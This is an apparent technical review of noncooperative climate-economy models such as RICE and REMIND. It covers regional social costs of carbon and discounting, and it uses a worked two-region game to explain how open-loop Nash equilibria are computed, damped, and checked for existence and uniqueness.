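Warming is proportional to cumulative emissions in the model of Cai and colleagues, so the first two factors reduce to the constant $\zeta$. The older climate block has five states, each with its own shadow price, so the effect of a ton of emissions on warming can't be written as a simple product. The abatement condition is the same except that the shadow price of carbon in the air replaces $\nu_i$.

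As a rough example, suppose a region has an annual output of 20 trillion dollars and loses 1% of it for each degree of warming. With $\zeta=0.0021$ degrees per billion tons, one more ton of carbon costs the region 42 cents a year at today's output. If output grows by 2% a year, population is constant, and the region discounts at 4.5% a year, the damages add up to about 17 dollars per ton of carbon, or 4.7 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide. If the whole world were equally vulnerable and had five times the region's output, the global figure would be 86 dollars per ton of carbon.

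The discount rate in this example follows from the region's own growth. A dollar matters less to people who will be richer, so the yearly rate $r_i$ satisfies

$$1+r_i=\frac{(1+\rho)\,u'(c_i(t))}{u'(c_i(t+1))}$$

where $u$ is utility per person and $c_i$ is consumption per person. With Cai and colleagues' preferences, a region where consumption per person grows by 1% a year discounts at 3.0%, and one where it grows by 4% discounts at 7.5%. For the slow-growing region, 100 dollars of damage fifty years from now is worth 23 dollars today. For the fast-growing region it is worth less than 3.

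Fast-growing regions still have reason to limit climate damage, because they will have more output to lose. If damage takes the same share of output in both regions, and that share equals 100 dollars a year at today's output, the loss in year fifty has a present value of 38 dollars for the slow-growing region and 19 for the fast-growing one. With logarithmic utility, which Nordhaus and Yang use, the heavier discounting and larger losses that come from growth per person cancel as long as consumption stays a fixed share of output. The social cost of carbon then rises in step with the region's output, which fits the finding of Hambel and colleagues that optimal carbon taxes are proportional to gross domestic product.

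Other researchers have calculated regional social costs with a discount rate chosen outside the model. Cai and colleagues instead use the rates implied by each region's own consumption path, and they confirm numerically that the present value of damages then equals their ratio of shadow prices. With an outside rate, the social cost would no longer be consistent with the region's best plan, because the region would value future damage differently from its other future income.

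Discount rates differ between regions only if capital can't move freely. *Win as a Team or Fail as Individuals* (Hillebrand, 2025) lets regions borrow and lend without limit on a world market, so they all face the same interest rate and discount future damage equally. It also uses a damage function, $1-\exp(-\gamma_i S)$, in which each additional unit of carbon in the air lowers region $i$'s output by the fraction $\gamma_i$. Mainly because the discount factor is common to all regions, Hillebrand can write each region's tax as a formula, whereas RICE-type studies have to compute it numerically.

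The discount rate and damage function have a large effect on how much noncooperative policies lower warming. Nordhaus and Yang combine logarithmic utility and a 3% discount rate with a damage exponent of 1.5, and their noncooperative policies lower warming in 2100 by 0.086 degrees compared with no policy. Eyckmans and Tulkens kept most of the same data but used linear utility, a 1.5% rate and an exponent of 3, and their open-loop equilibrium lowers warming by 0.40 degrees. With linear utility an extra dollar is worth as much to the rich as to the poor, so growth does not add to the discount rate. Eyckmans and Tulkens changed all three assumptions together and also grouped countries differently, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

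Other regions' emissions affect a region's social cost mainly through the stock $M(s)$, and the strength of the effect depends on the shapes of the damage and forcing functions. If damage grows faster than warming, an extra ton does more harm when others emit more. The logarithm in the forcing equation has the opposite effect. If damage is proportional to the square of warming and delays in the climate are ignored, the harm from one more ton rises until the carbon in the air reaches 2.7 times its preindustrial level, then falls. It varies by only about 6% between two and three times the preindustrial level, so a region in such a model has little reason to change its plan when others emit more. If warming is instead proportional to cumulative emissions, the harm from one more ton keeps rising as emissions accumulate, and the regions' plans depend more on each other.

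### How much to invest

For capital, consider a region that consumes one dollar less in period $t-1$ and invests it. In period $t$ it has $F_K$ dollars of extra output, where $F_K=\partial Y_i/\partial K_i$, and it still owns the $1-\delta$ dollars of capital that have not worn out. The extra output also causes $\sigma_i(1-\mu_i)F_K$ tons of emissions, and each ton costs the region $\mathrm{SCC}_i$. The plan is best when

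$$(1+\rho)\frac{U_i'(C_i(t-1))}{U_i'(C_i(t))}=F_K(t)\,\big[1-\sigma_i(t)(1-\mu_i(t))\,\mathrm{SCC}_i(t)\big]+1-\delta$$

The left-hand side is the return the region needs to make up for consuming later. Without climate damage, the bracket would equal 1 and the equation would be the usual rule for saving in a growth model.

The deduction is small at moderate carbon values. Suppose a dollar of capital adds 0.10 dollars of output a year and each dollar of output emits 0.3 kg of carbon dioxide, so the dollar of capital causes 0.03 kg of emissions a year. At a carbon value of 20 dollars a ton, these emissions cost 0.0006 dollars, which lowers the return from 10% to 9.94%. At 200 dollars a ton, the return falls to 9.4%.

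In most versions of RICE, damage and abatement costs are shares of output, so they also rise when capital adds output. With Chen and Shi's equations the bracket becomes

$$(1-D_i)(1-\theta_{1,i}\mu_i^{\theta_2})-\sigma_i(1-\mu_i)\,\mathrm{SCC}_i$$

If damage takes 2% of output and abatement takes 1%, together they lower a 10% return by about 0.3 percentage points. The region loses this much whether or not it considers its effect on the climate.

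RICE has a carbon charge on capital because it ties emissions to output. In Hillebrand's model, firms buy fossil fuel as a separate input and use it until its marginal product, after damage, equals its price plus the carbon tax. They rent capital until its marginal product, after damage, equals the interest rate. This rule has no carbon term because firms already pay for the carbon when they buy the fuel. More capital still leads firms to burn more fuel, so the two models' outcomes differ less than one would expect from their equations.

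### Why noncooperation affects emissions more than capital

Suppose a region bears a tenth of the world's damage. A ton of emissions costs the world 200 dollars, but the region acting alone counts only its own loss of 20 dollars. The figures are those of the capital example, except that 0.3 kg per dollar is now emissions before any abatement. The backstop price is 500 dollars a ton, and $\theta_2=2.6$.

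| Value of a ton of CO2 | Control rate | Emissions per dollar of output | Reduction in the return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dollars | 13% | 0.26 kg | 0.05 points |
| 200 dollars | 56% | 0.13 kg | 0.26 points |

The control rate more than quadruples when the region counts all the damage, while the return on capital changes by only a fifth of a percentage point. Slower warming is the only benefit of abatement in these models, so a region that ignores nine tenths of the damage also ignores nine tenths of the benefit of abating. Capital mainly produces goods that the region keeps, and the carbon charge reduces the return on capital only slightly. If the region needs the same return as before and capital has an output share of 0.3, the higher carbon value lowers its long-run capital stock by about 3%.

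The deduction rises with the carbon value only up to a point, because the region also removes more of its emissions and so emits less carbon per dollar of output. In this example the deduction peaks at 0.27 points, when the carbon value is about 230 dollars a ton, and falls to zero at the backstop price. Noncooperation could distort investment much more in a region with high emissions per dollar of output and costly abatement. If the region emitted 1 kg per dollar of output and could not abate, raising the carbon value from 20 to 200 dollars a ton would lower its return by 1.8 points.

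### North and South with damage in both periods

In the earlier game, North and South suffered damage only once, at the end, so it made no difference to them when they emitted. In a more realistic version, carbon does damage in every period. In each period, a region gains $10e-e^2/2$ from emitting $e$ and loses $0.05S^2$, where $S$ is the carbon stock, the total both regions have emitted by the end of that period. The stock starts at zero. There are still two periods, with no discounting, no capital and no natural removal of carbon.

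Let North emit $e_1$ and $e_2$, and let South emit $f_1$ and $f_2$, which North takes as given. The stocks are $S_1=e_1+f_1$ and $S_2=S_1+e_2+f_2$, and North's payoff is

$$10e_1-\tfrac{1}{2}e_1^2+10e_2-\tfrac{1}{2}e_2^2-0.05S_1^2-0.05S_2^2$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $e_1$ and $e_2$ to zero gives

$$10-e_1=0.1S_1+0.1S_2,\qquad 10-e_2=0.1S_2$$

Each left-hand side is North's marginal abatement cost, which is what it gives up by emitting one unit less, and each right-hand side is its social cost of carbon. The discount and persistence factors are all 1, so the social cost is a sum of marginal damages of $0.1S$. It includes the current period's damage because carbon does harm at once in this game, whereas in Eyckmans and Tulkens' model the harm starts one period later. A unit emitted in the first period therefore does damage in both periods, while a unit emitted in the second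 does damage only in that period.

The regions are identical, so in a symmetric equilibrium $f_1=e_1$ and $f_2=e_2$. This symmetry comes in only after taking the derivatives. Using it earlier would make North choose South's emissions too, which is the cooperative problem. The conditions become

$$1.4e_1+0.2e_2=10,\qquad 0.2e_1+1.2e_2=10$$

and their solution is $e_1=250/41$ and $e_2=300/41$.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 |
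|---|---|---|
| Emissions per region | 6.10 | 7.32 |
| Carbon stock at the end of the period | 12.20 | 26.83 |
| Regional social cost of carbon | 3.90 | 2.68 |
| Benefit from emitting, per region | 42.39 | 46.40 |
| Damage, per region | 7.44 | 35.99 |

Each region's payoff is 45.36. With no policy, each would emit 10 in both periods, the stock would reach 40, and the payoff would be 0.

Emissions are lower in the first period because early carbon does more damage, but this timing brings only a small gain. With South's plan unchanged, North's payoff would fall to 44.97 if it split the same total equally, emitting 6.71 in each period, and to 31.22 if it made no cuts at all.

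The two conditions also give North's best response to any plan of South's:

$$1.2e_1+0.1e_2=10-0.2f_1-0.1f_2,\qquad 0.1e_1+1.1e_2=10-0.1f_1-0.1f_2$$

If South abandoned its cuts and emitted 10 in both periods, North's best plan would be to emit 5.27 in the first period and 6.79 in the second. Over the two periods, South would emit 6.59 more than in equilibrium and North 1.35 less, so North would offset about a fifth of South's extra carbon.

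## Computing the equilibrium

North and South needed only two linear equations. A RICE-type game has thousands of unknowns and nonlinear equations, so modellers find the plans numerically. They usually do so by iterated best response, as Nordhaus and Yang did for the first RICE equilibrium. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a last year well beyond the years of interest, and decide what value each region puts on the capital and carbon left over at that date.
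2. Guess a complete plan for every region.
3. For each region, hold the other regions' plans at the guess and solve for the plan that gives this region the highest welfare.
4. Form a new guess from these best responses, either by adopting them in full or by moving only part of the way towards them, which modellers call damping.
5. Compare the new guess with the old one. Stop if no plan has changed by more than a small tolerance, and otherwise go back to step 3.

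If the plans stop changing, each one is a best response to the others, so together they form an open-loop Nash equilibrium. Chen and Shi state this as a proposition about their algorithm. The proposition does not guarantee that the plans will stop changing, or that the game has only one equilibrium.

### North and South, round by round

In the version of the game with damage in both periods, suppose both regions start from the cooperative plan, which is to emit 4.24 in the first period and 5.93 in the second. In every round, each region computes its best response to the other's latest plan and adopts it in full.

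| Round | Emissions per region, period 1 | Emissions per region, period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.24 | 5.93 |
| 1 | 6.50 | 7.58 |
| 2 | 6.01 | 7.26 |
| 3 | 6.12 | 7.33 |
| 4 | 6.09 | 7.31 |
| 5 | 6.10 | 7.32 |

The fifth round agrees with the exact solution, 250/41 and 300/41, to two decimals.

In round 1 each region responds to its neighbour's low emissions by emitting more, and because both do so at once, they overshoot the equilibrium. In round 2 each region faces more carbon than it had planned for and cuts back slightly too far. The gap between first-period emissions and their equilibrium value is −1.86 at the starting guess, then 0.40, −0.08 and 0.02 after rounds 1, 2 and 3.

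After the first rounds, each round multiplies the gap by −0.2075. This factor is negative because a region cuts its own emissions when emissions elsewhere rise. Its magnitude is the share of the extra emissions that the region offsets, about a fifth, as when North responded to South abandoning its cuts.

### Solving one region's problem

Most of the computing time goes into step 3. The modeller writes the region's problem as one large optimisation, with the controls and states at every date as unknowns and the equations for capital, carbon and temperature as constraints. A nonlinear solver then improves the plan until no small change raises welfare. The solution satisfies the conditions for abatement and investment, so the modeller does not have to program them. The solver also reports the shadow prices of carbon and capital, which give the regional social cost of carbon directly, as Cai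 and colleagues point out.

Nordhaus and Yang wrote RICE in GAMS, the General Algebraic Modeling System, a language for stating optimisation problems and passing them to a solver. They attributed much of the delay in finishing the model to the difficulty of finding a satisfactory algorithm. Solving the full model, including the search for the welfare weights of the cooperative run, took about six hours on a 486 processor, a common chip in the early 1990s.

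Chen and Shi used Matlab with CasADi, a free optimisation toolkit that computes derivatives automatically. They published their code, and *A Matlab and CasADi-based Implementation of RICE Dynamic Game* (Chen and Shi, 2022) describes its files and lists the parameter values. The consumption equation in that paper multiplies net output by the saving rate, but the factor should be one minus the saving rate, as in the payoff formula that follows.

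Large problems also need a good starting point. GAMS often cannot reliably solve a problem with more than 100,000 variables and equations unless it starts from the saved results of an earlier run, according to *Solution algorithms for regional interactions in large-scale integrated assessment models* (Leimbach, Schultes and colleagues, 2017). Iterated best response supplies such a starting point from the second round on, because each region's previous plan is close to its next one.

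### Choosing the horizon

The regions' problems have no natural last year, but solving them numerically requires one. Chen and Shi assign no value to the final state, so the control rates in their equilibrium fall near the end of their 600-year horizon. A long horizon can push this distortion far into the future, as in the 2016 version of DICE, which runs for 500 years with a terminal value of zero.

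Cai and colleagues stop after 300 years and add an estimate of welfare from then on:

$$V_i=\frac{L_i(300)}{1-\beta}\;u\!\left(\frac{0.75\,Y^{D}_i(300)}{L_i(300)}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the yearly discount factor of 0.985 and $Y^D_i$ is output after climate damage. The formula assumes that consumption stays at 75% of that year's output forever and that the population stays constant. Output depends on the region's capital and carbon at that date, so both keep a value at the end.

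The estimate of utility after year 300 can be crude because it carries little weight. Utility 300 years ahead counts for about 1% as much as utility today. People will also be much richer by then, which makes the utility values even smaller under this model's utility function. To test the cut-off, Cai and colleagues solved the model again over 400 years and found little change in the first hundred years.

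The two-period example shows how much cutting the horizon short can distort emissions near the end. If the modeller dropped the second period, each region would emit 8.33 in the first period instead of 6.10, because it would ignore the later harm from its carbon. A terminal charge of 2.68 per unit of carbon remaining after the first period brings emissions back to 6.10. This charge equals the social cost of carbon in the second period, so a terminal value works well if it puts roughly the right price on the final state.

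Some models use much shorter horizons. WITCH, the World Induced Technical Change Hybrid model, has 17 regions and five-year steps and ends in 2150, according to the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium's documentation page *Snapshot of WITCH*. It therefore counts only fifty years of damage from a ton emitted in 2100, unless a terminal value accounts for later damage.

### Updating regions together or in turn

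Chen and Shi update all regions together, with each region responding to the plans of the previous round. They interpret the rounds as climate negotiations in which the regions reveal their plans for the whole horizon and then return with revised ones. In a model with twelve regions and 120 five-year steps, they started from the cooperative plan and ran 21 rounds without damping. After five rounds, the change from one round to the next was close to zero.

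A modeller can also update the regions in turn, so that each responds to the others' newest plans. If North moves first in the example, it responds to South's cooperative plan with 6.50 and 7.58. South then responds with 6.01 and 7.26, North with 6.12 and 7.33, and South with 6.09 and 7.31. These are the same numbers as in the table, but each line now takes one optimisation instead of two. The advantage shrinks on a computer with many processors, because when the regions update together, it can solve all of a round's optimisations at the same time.

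Nordhaus and Yang do not make clear whether they updated the regions' plans together or in turn. They held the other regions' plans at their values from "the previous iteration", which means updating together if an iteration is a full cycle through the regions, and in turn if it is the optimisation of one region. The equilibrium is open-loop either way, although Leimbach and colleagues label it closed-loop.

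### Why many regions may need damping

With two regions, updating together works well because each offsets only a fifth of the other's deviation. With more regions, each one responds to the deviations of all the others at once. Suppose $n$ identical regions all emit slightly more than their equilibrium amount, by a gap $d$. Each region sees an excess of $(n-1)d$ from the others and cuts its own emissions by 0.2075 times that excess. The next gap is therefore

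$$d_{\text{new}}=-0.2075\,(n-1)\,d$$

The factor is −0.83 with five regions, so the plans still converge, though slowly. It is −1.04 with six regions and −2.28 with twelve, so in both cases every round moves the plans further from the equilibrium.

Damping reduces the overshoot. With a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1, the new guess is $\omega$ times the best response plus $1-\omega$ times the old guess, and the factor becomes

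$$1-\omega\,[1+0.2075\,(n-1)]$$

For twelve regions and a weight of 0.1, this is 0.67. The next table shows the iteration for twelve regions, again starting from their cooperative plan, with emissions limited to between 0 and 10. Each pair gives a region's emissions in the two periods.

| Round | No damping | Damping weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.04, 0.61 | 0.04, 0.61 |
| 1 | 7.05, 7.80 | 0.74, 1.33 |
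| 2 | 0, 0 | 1.19, 1.85 |
| 3 | 7.63, 8.40 | 1.47, 2.24 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 1.64, 2.52 |
| 10 | 0, 0 | 1.81, 3.29 |
| 20 | 0, 0 | 1.70, 3.57 |
| 40 | 0, 0 | 1.66, 3.64 |

Without damping, the regions alternate forever between high emissions and none. If the others emit nothing, each region does best by emitting 7.63 and 8.40. If the others all emit that much, the carbon stock is so large that each region does best by emitting nothing. In a climate model, this would appear as control rates that jump between their limits from round to round. With damping, the plans settle at the equilibrium of 1.66 and 3.64.

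Convergence is slow in the last rounds because the factor of 0.67 applies only to deviations that raise or lower emissions in both periods. A deviation that shifts emissions from one period to the other changes the carbon stock less, so the regions hardly respond to it. The damping weight alone then determines how fast the gap closes, and it shrinks by only 14% a round.

A weight of 0.5 would be faster here, because every kind of gap would shrink by more than a third each round. The iteration no longer converges if the weight is above about 0.61. A weight of 0.1 is safer, but even that fails once the example has more than 92 regions.

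Damping also affects the stopping rule in step 5. With a weight of 0.1, the guess moves only a tenth of the way to the best response each round, so a small change between rounds doesn't mean the plans are close to equilibrium. In round 20 of the damped run, second-period emissions change by only 0.01 although they are still 0.07 from their final value. Comparing each plan with the region's undamped best response is a more reliable test.

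Updating the regions' plans in turn converges without damping in the twelve-region example, and each full pass eventually roughly halves the remaining distance to the equilibrium. All regions suffer the same damage in this game, so each best response raises the same quantity, the sum of all regions' benefits minus the damage to a single region. This quantity has a single maximum, at the equilibrium, so the updates converge there. The argument also holds if the regions' damages are proportional to each other, but it does not carry over exactly to RICE, where damage also reduces output, saving and later emissions.

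Chen and Shi's twelve regions converged without damping even though they all updated simultaneously, probably because regions in RICE respond much less to one another than North and South do. With quadratic damage and logarithmic forcing, the harm from one more ton barely depends on how much carbon others emit. If that harm rises by 6%, a region with Chen and Shi's abatement cost function and a cost exponent of 2.6 raises its control rate by about 4%, for example from 13.0% to 13.5% of its emissions. The combined response of eleven such regions is still small.

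Damping matters more when the regions' plans depend more strongly on each other. This happens when damage rises steeply with carbon, when many players each bear a substantial share of the damage, or when marginal abatement costs rise slowly, so that a small change in the value of carbon causes a large change in emissions. Cai and colleagues use a damping weight of 0.1 in a model that links warming to cumulative emissions and includes a permit market.

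### Solving all the conditions at once

Another approach treats the optimality conditions of all regions as one system of equations and solves for every plan together. This is how the previous section solved the game between North and South. For twelve identical regions, the two conditions are

$$3.4e_1+1.2e_2=10,\qquad 1.2e_1+2.2e_2=10$$

and they give 1.66 and 3.64 directly.

A climate model has far more equations. In the model of Cai and colleagues, leaving out permits, each region has five unknowns a year: consumption, the control rate, capital and the two shadow prices. Twelve regions and the stock of cumulative emissions make 61 unknowns a year, or 18,300 over 300 years. The model fixes capital and carbon in the first year but the shadow prices only in the last, so the equations can't be solved year by year from the start. A computer has to solve for all the years at once.

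The usual method for solving such a system is Newton's method, which replaces the equations with a linear approximation around the current guess, solves the approximation, and repeats from the new guess. Each step accounts for the regions' responses to one another, so these responses don't cause the overshooting that undamped best-response iteration produces. Once the guess is close to the solution, the method needs only a few more steps.

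Solving all regions' first-order conditions as one system of equations has three drawbacks. Newton's method may fail if the first guess is poor. When a control reaches its limit, for example when a region already removes all its emissions, some equations become inequalities, which need a special solver. The conditions can also hold at a plan that is not the region's best, such as one that gives lower welfare than all nearby plans. Iterated best response uses an optimiser to search for each region's maximum welfare, and it needs only a program for one region. It therefore suits modellers who already have a working DICE-type model.

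### Finding prices when regions trade

If regions trade, the modeller has to find prices as well as plans. Prices are right when the total amount regions want to buy equals the total amount they want to sell in every period. The usual method adds a price update to step 4, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything in surplus.

Cai and colleagues do this for emission permits. They guess a path of permit prices and a path of emissions for every region. Each region then chooses its investment, control rates and permit purchases, taking the prices and the other regions' emissions as given. The algorithm next moves each region's emissions a tenth of the way to the new best plan and changes the price $m(t)$ in each year according to

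$$m_{\text{new}}(t)=m_{\text{old}}(t)\,\exp\Big(0.1\sum_i P_i(t)\Big)$$

where $P_i$ is the number of permits that region $i$ wants to buy, in billions of tons of carbon, and is negative for a seller. If the regions together want to buy 0.5 billion tons more than others want to sell, the price rises by 5%. The rounds continue until prices, emissions and purchases all stop changing.

This rule keeps a positive price above zero, so the price in an oversupplied market moves towards zero a little in each round without reaching it. A first guess of zero would stay at zero. The rule also adjusts prices more slowly when the market is small. The emission caps in their main scenario add up to about 12.3 billion tons in 2020 and 0.47 billion in 2060, so a shortage equal to 10% of the caps raises the price by 13% a round in 2020 but only 0.5% in 2060.

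Leimbach and colleagues avoid this by dividing the imbalance by the size of the market. REMIND has eleven regions that trade oil, coal, gas, biomass, uranium, emission permits and a general good. In each round every region maximises its own welfare at the current prices, subject to a budget that its trade must balance over the whole period. The price of each good in each year then changes according to

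$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}\left(1-\eta\,\frac{\text{exports}-\text{imports}}{\text{world consumption}}\right)$$

where exports and imports are totals over all regions and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The modellers choose $\eta$ from experience and can vary it over time.

With about a hundred prices moving at once, trade can swing more and more widely from round to round. Modellers prevent this in two ways. First, they make each region expect the price to fall if it exports more than in the previous round, and to rise if it imports more. If this expectation stayed in place, regions could act like monopolists and change the result, so the modellers phase it out once the markets are close to balance. Second, they add a cost on changing trade, proportional to the square of the change since the previous round. This cost disappears when trade stops changing, so it does not alter the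 solution.

A penalty on changes between rounds slows updates as damping does, but it enters each region's own optimization problem. In the twelve-region example, suppose that in each period each region also loses $(\kappa/2)$ times the squared change in its emissions since the last round. If we ignore the limits on emissions, simultaneous updating converges once $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.81.

Leimbach and colleagues call this the Nash algorithm and compare it with a joint optimisation of all regions, whose welfare weights they adjust until each region's trade balances. Both versions use GAMS with the solver CONOPT3. They ran two scenarios from six starting points each, and these are the median times:

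| Method | Median run time | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint optimisation of all regions | 42.4 hours | about 10 |
| Separate regions, one after another | 4.2 hours | 30 to 100 |
| Separate regions, in parallel | 2.3 hours | 30 to 100 |

Solving the regions separately takes more rounds than solving them together, but each round takes much less time, because the time to solve a nonlinear problem grows much faster than its size. The separate method also depended less on the starting point. Solving eleven regions in parallel was less than twice as fast as solving them one after another, perhaps because each round lasts until the slowest region is solved.

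This version of REMIND contains no climate damage, so regions do not free-ride on each other's emission cuts in its Nash solution. Without spillovers between regions, the two methods should give the same market equilibrium, and they nearly did, with consumption differing by at most 0.07%. This close match is good evidence that the price loop works, but it does not test the algorithm on a climate game.

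When the model includes learning by doing, which makes technologies such as solar power cheaper as the world builds more of them, the regions' problems affect each other in a similar way. Each region then takes as given the capacity that other regions built in the previous round, just as a region in RICE takes the others' emissions as given. Leimbach and colleagues suggest using the algorithm for climate damage as well. The current REMIND documentation, the Potsdam Institute's *80 optimization*, lists convergence tests for temperature and the social cost of carbon, so a loop for damage now appears to exist. It also describes a single-region version with fixed prices, which runs in minutes and helps find errors before starting the full loop.

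IAMC's *Model concept, solver and details* describes the noncooperative solution of WITCH as an open-loop Nash equilibrium in which regions affect each other through the climate, fuel prices, knowledge and the falling cost of wind and solar power. When computing one region's best response, a modeller therefore has to hold more fixed than in RICE, including the other regions' fuel use, research and installed capacity as well as their emissions. WITCH also runs in GAMS and uses CONOPT, according to the company that sells GAMS.

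## Checking the computed equilibrium

Once the plans stop changing, they are an equilibrium only if each region's plan is its best response to the other regions' plans, which a solver can't always guarantee.

### What convergence proves

If the iteration converges and each region's plan is its best response to the others' plans, Chen and Shi's proposition about their algorithm applies, and the run proves that an equilibrium exists.

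It is hard to verify that a plan is the best one. Solvers such as CONOPT find a local optimum, a plan that no small change improves, but a very different plan might still be better.

The iteration can converge to plans that are not an equilibrium. Suppose North and South play for one period and damage levels off, as it might once a glacier has melted completely. A region that emits $e$ gains $10e-e^2/2$. Each unit of carbon reduces each region's payoff by 6 until the total reaches 10, and further units do no more harm. If both regions emit 4, the marginal gain and marginal damage are both 6, so no small change helps. If the solver starts near 4 for both regions, the iteration converges there, with a payoff of −16 each. But North could get −10 by emitting 10 while South emits 4, because only the first ten units of carbon do damage. In the only equilibrium, both regions emit 10.

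The same caution applies to methods that use the optimality conditions. Cai describes a procedure that, in every round, resets each period's carbon tax to that period's social cost of carbon. The condition for abatement holds when the procedure stops, but that condition also holds at 4 and 4 in the example.

### When a game must have exactly one equilibrium

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, gave general conditions under which an equilibrium exists. Applied to a climate game, they are:

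- The possible plans form a closed, bounded and convex set. Convex means that a mixture of two possible plans is also possible.
- Each region's welfare changes continuously with all the plans.
- Each region's welfare is concave in its own plan. A plan halfway between two others must give the region at least the average of their welfare, whatever the other regions do.

Rosen lets one player's options depend on what the others choose, so the result also covers a shared cap on emissions.

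Uniqueness needs a stronger condition that involves all the regions together. Let $U$ and $V$ be any two different combinations of plans, and let $\nabla_i J_i$ be the list of region $i$'s marginal payoffs from its own choices. The game has a single equilibrium if there are positive weights $r_i$ such that

$$\sum_i r_i\,\big[\nabla_i J_i(U)-\nabla_i J_i(V)\big]\cdot(U_i-V_i)<0$$

Rosen's diagonal strict concavity condition rules out multiple equilibria. With one player it is ordinary strict concavity, but with several it also limits how strongly the players can affect each other's marginal payoffs. Suppose each of two regions gains $10e-e^2/2$ from its own emissions $e$ and loses $2ef$, where $f$ is the other region's emissions. Each region's payoff is strictly concave in $e$, and its best response is $10-2f$, or zero if that is negative. The game still has three equilibria: both regions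 emit 3⅓, or either one emits 10 while the other emits nothing.

Models like RICE need not meet even the conditions for existence, because damage multiplies output. Suppose output before damage is $K^{0.3}$, where $K$ is capital, and a region compares two plans. With 1 unit of capital and a 50% loss from damage, it keeps 0.50. With 4 units of capital and a 10% loss, it keeps 1.36. The average is 0.93, but the halfway plan, with 2.5 units of capital and a 30% loss, leaves 0.92. This happens because extra capital adds more to output when damage is low. With damage of a few percent the effect is tiny, and rising abatement costs probably outweigh it.

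The climate equations can also break concavity. With quadratic damage and logarithmic forcing, the harm from one more ton eventually falls as carbon builds up, so a region that has already emitted a lot has less reason to limit its emissions. The emissions equation is another source of non-concavity because it multiplies $1-\mu_i$ by output, but this problem disappears if the region chooses its emissions in tons instead of a control rate.

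Even a single decision maker's problem can be non-convex and therefore hard to solve. *Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics* (2018) describes the planning problem in DICE this way, and Chen and Shi describe their joint problem for all twelve regions the same way. According to Abraham (2015), in *New Results on the Existence of Open Loop Nash Equilibria*, the usual analysis of games over time with optimal control theory gives existence results mainly for linear-quadratic games, in which the stocks follow linear equations and the payoffs are quadratic. The game between North and South has this form, but RICE does not. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a game that fails them may still have exactly one equilibrium.

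### What modellers rely on instead

Nordhaus and Yang argued that RICE is a finite game with perfect information and that such games have equilibria that backward induction can find. That result doesn't apply directly to RICE, because it is for games in which players move one at a time and choose among a finite number of moves, whereas regions in RICE move simultaneously and choose from a continuous range.

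The better evidence is numerical. For example, Nordhaus and Yang found that different starting guesses led to the same result. Aleshina and colleagues, who add methane to a twelve-region RICE model, say that convergence is not guaranteed in general but was quick in their case.

Agreement between runs is stronger evidence of a unique equilibrium when their starting guesses differ more widely. If damage in the glacier example levels off at a total of 12 instead of 10, the game has two equilibria, one in which both regions emit 4 and one in which both emit 10. The iteration leads to 4 if both regions start below 5, and to 10 if both start above 5. Ten runs with starting guesses between 0 and 5 would therefore all lead to 4 and miss the other equilibrium. Damage in the published versions of RICE rises smoothly, which makes a second equilibrium less likely there, but the convergence of a few runs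 does not rule one out.

### One function for North and South

The two-period game with damage in both periods allows a proof, using the quantity that made updating in turn converge. Let $B(x)=10x-x^2/2$ be the benefit from emitting $x$. North emits $e_1$ and $e_2$, South emits $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the carbon stocks are $S_1$ and $S_2$. Now define

$$P=B(e_1)+B(e_2)+B(f_1)+B(f_2)-0.05S_1^2-0.05S_2^2$$

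$P$ is the benefit of both regions minus the damage to one of them. It differs from North's payoff only by South's benefit, which North's plan does not affect, so when North changes its plan, $P$ changes by exactly as much as North's payoff. The same holds for South. Differentiating $P$ with respect to $e_1$ and $e_2$ therefore gives North's two first-order conditions, and differentiating with respect to $f_1$ and $f_2$ gives South's.

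$P$ is strictly concave, because each benefit is strictly concave and each damage term subtracts a square. It has one maximum, and no other point satisfies all four conditions. Neither region can gain by deviating alone from the maximum, since any such gain would raise $P$. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium.

When the regions update in turn, each best response raises $P$ towards its maximum:

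| Step | New emissions in the two periods | $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start, both regions | 4.24, 5.93 | 125.97 |
| North responds | 6.50, 7.58 | 130.90 |
| South responds | 6.01, 7.26 | 134.01 |
| North responds | 6.12, 7.33 | 134.14 |
| Equilibrium, both regions | 6.10, 7.32 | 134.15 |

Updating both regions at the same time does not guarantee that $P$ rises, because two changes that each raise $P$ alone can lower it together. This is why the undamped iteration swung between extremes with twelve regions.

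A higher $P$ does not mean higher welfare, because $P$ counts the damage once although both regions suffer it. The table starts from the cooperative plan, where $P$ is lower than at the equilibrium but each region's payoff is higher, at 50.85 against 45.36.

Game theorists call $P$ a potential function. *Open-loop potential difference games with inequality constraints* (2020) extends the idea to games over time, calling such a game a potential game if the solution of a single optimal control problem is an open-loop Nash equilibrium. A modeller with a potential game can solve that problem instead of computing rounds of best responses.

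If the regions' damages differ only by a constant factor, dividing each region's payoff by its factor restores the argument. This fails if the regions discount the future at different rates, because the ratio between their damages then changes over time. It also fails if one region gains from warming, as Russia does in Cai and colleagues' results, because dividing by a negative factor turns that region's best plan into its worst.

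Capital is a more basic obstacle to the existence of $P$, which requires South's emissions to affect North's marginal payoff from investing exactly as much as North's investment affects South's marginal payoff from emitting. When damage multiplies output, an extra ton from South makes North's capital less productive, so the first effect is negative. But if North invests more and keeps its emissions on the planned path, nothing changes for South, so the second effect is zero. No choice of weights makes the two equal. With mild damage the mismatch is small, so RICE may behave much like a potential game, but the proof doesn't apply to it.

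### A checklist for a computed solution

Without a proof, a modeller can still test the solution. Each test in the table can expose a different kind of error.

| Test | Symptom of failure |
|---|---|
| Solve each region's problem again with the other plans fixed, from several first guesses | A region finds a clearly better plan |
| Start the whole iteration from very different plans | The runs end at different plans |
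| Lengthen the horizon | Plans change in the years of interest |
| Shorten the time step | Emissions or carbon values shift |
| Compare the marginal abatement cost with the social cost of carbon | The two differ where the control rate is between its limits |
| Look at the last decades | Abatement and saving fall towards the end |

**Profitable deviations.** The first test measures how far the plans are from an equilibrium. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) defines an $\varepsilon$-open-loop Nash equilibrium as a set of plans from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own. Gains in welfare units are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert them to dollars by dividing by the shadow price of capital in the first period.

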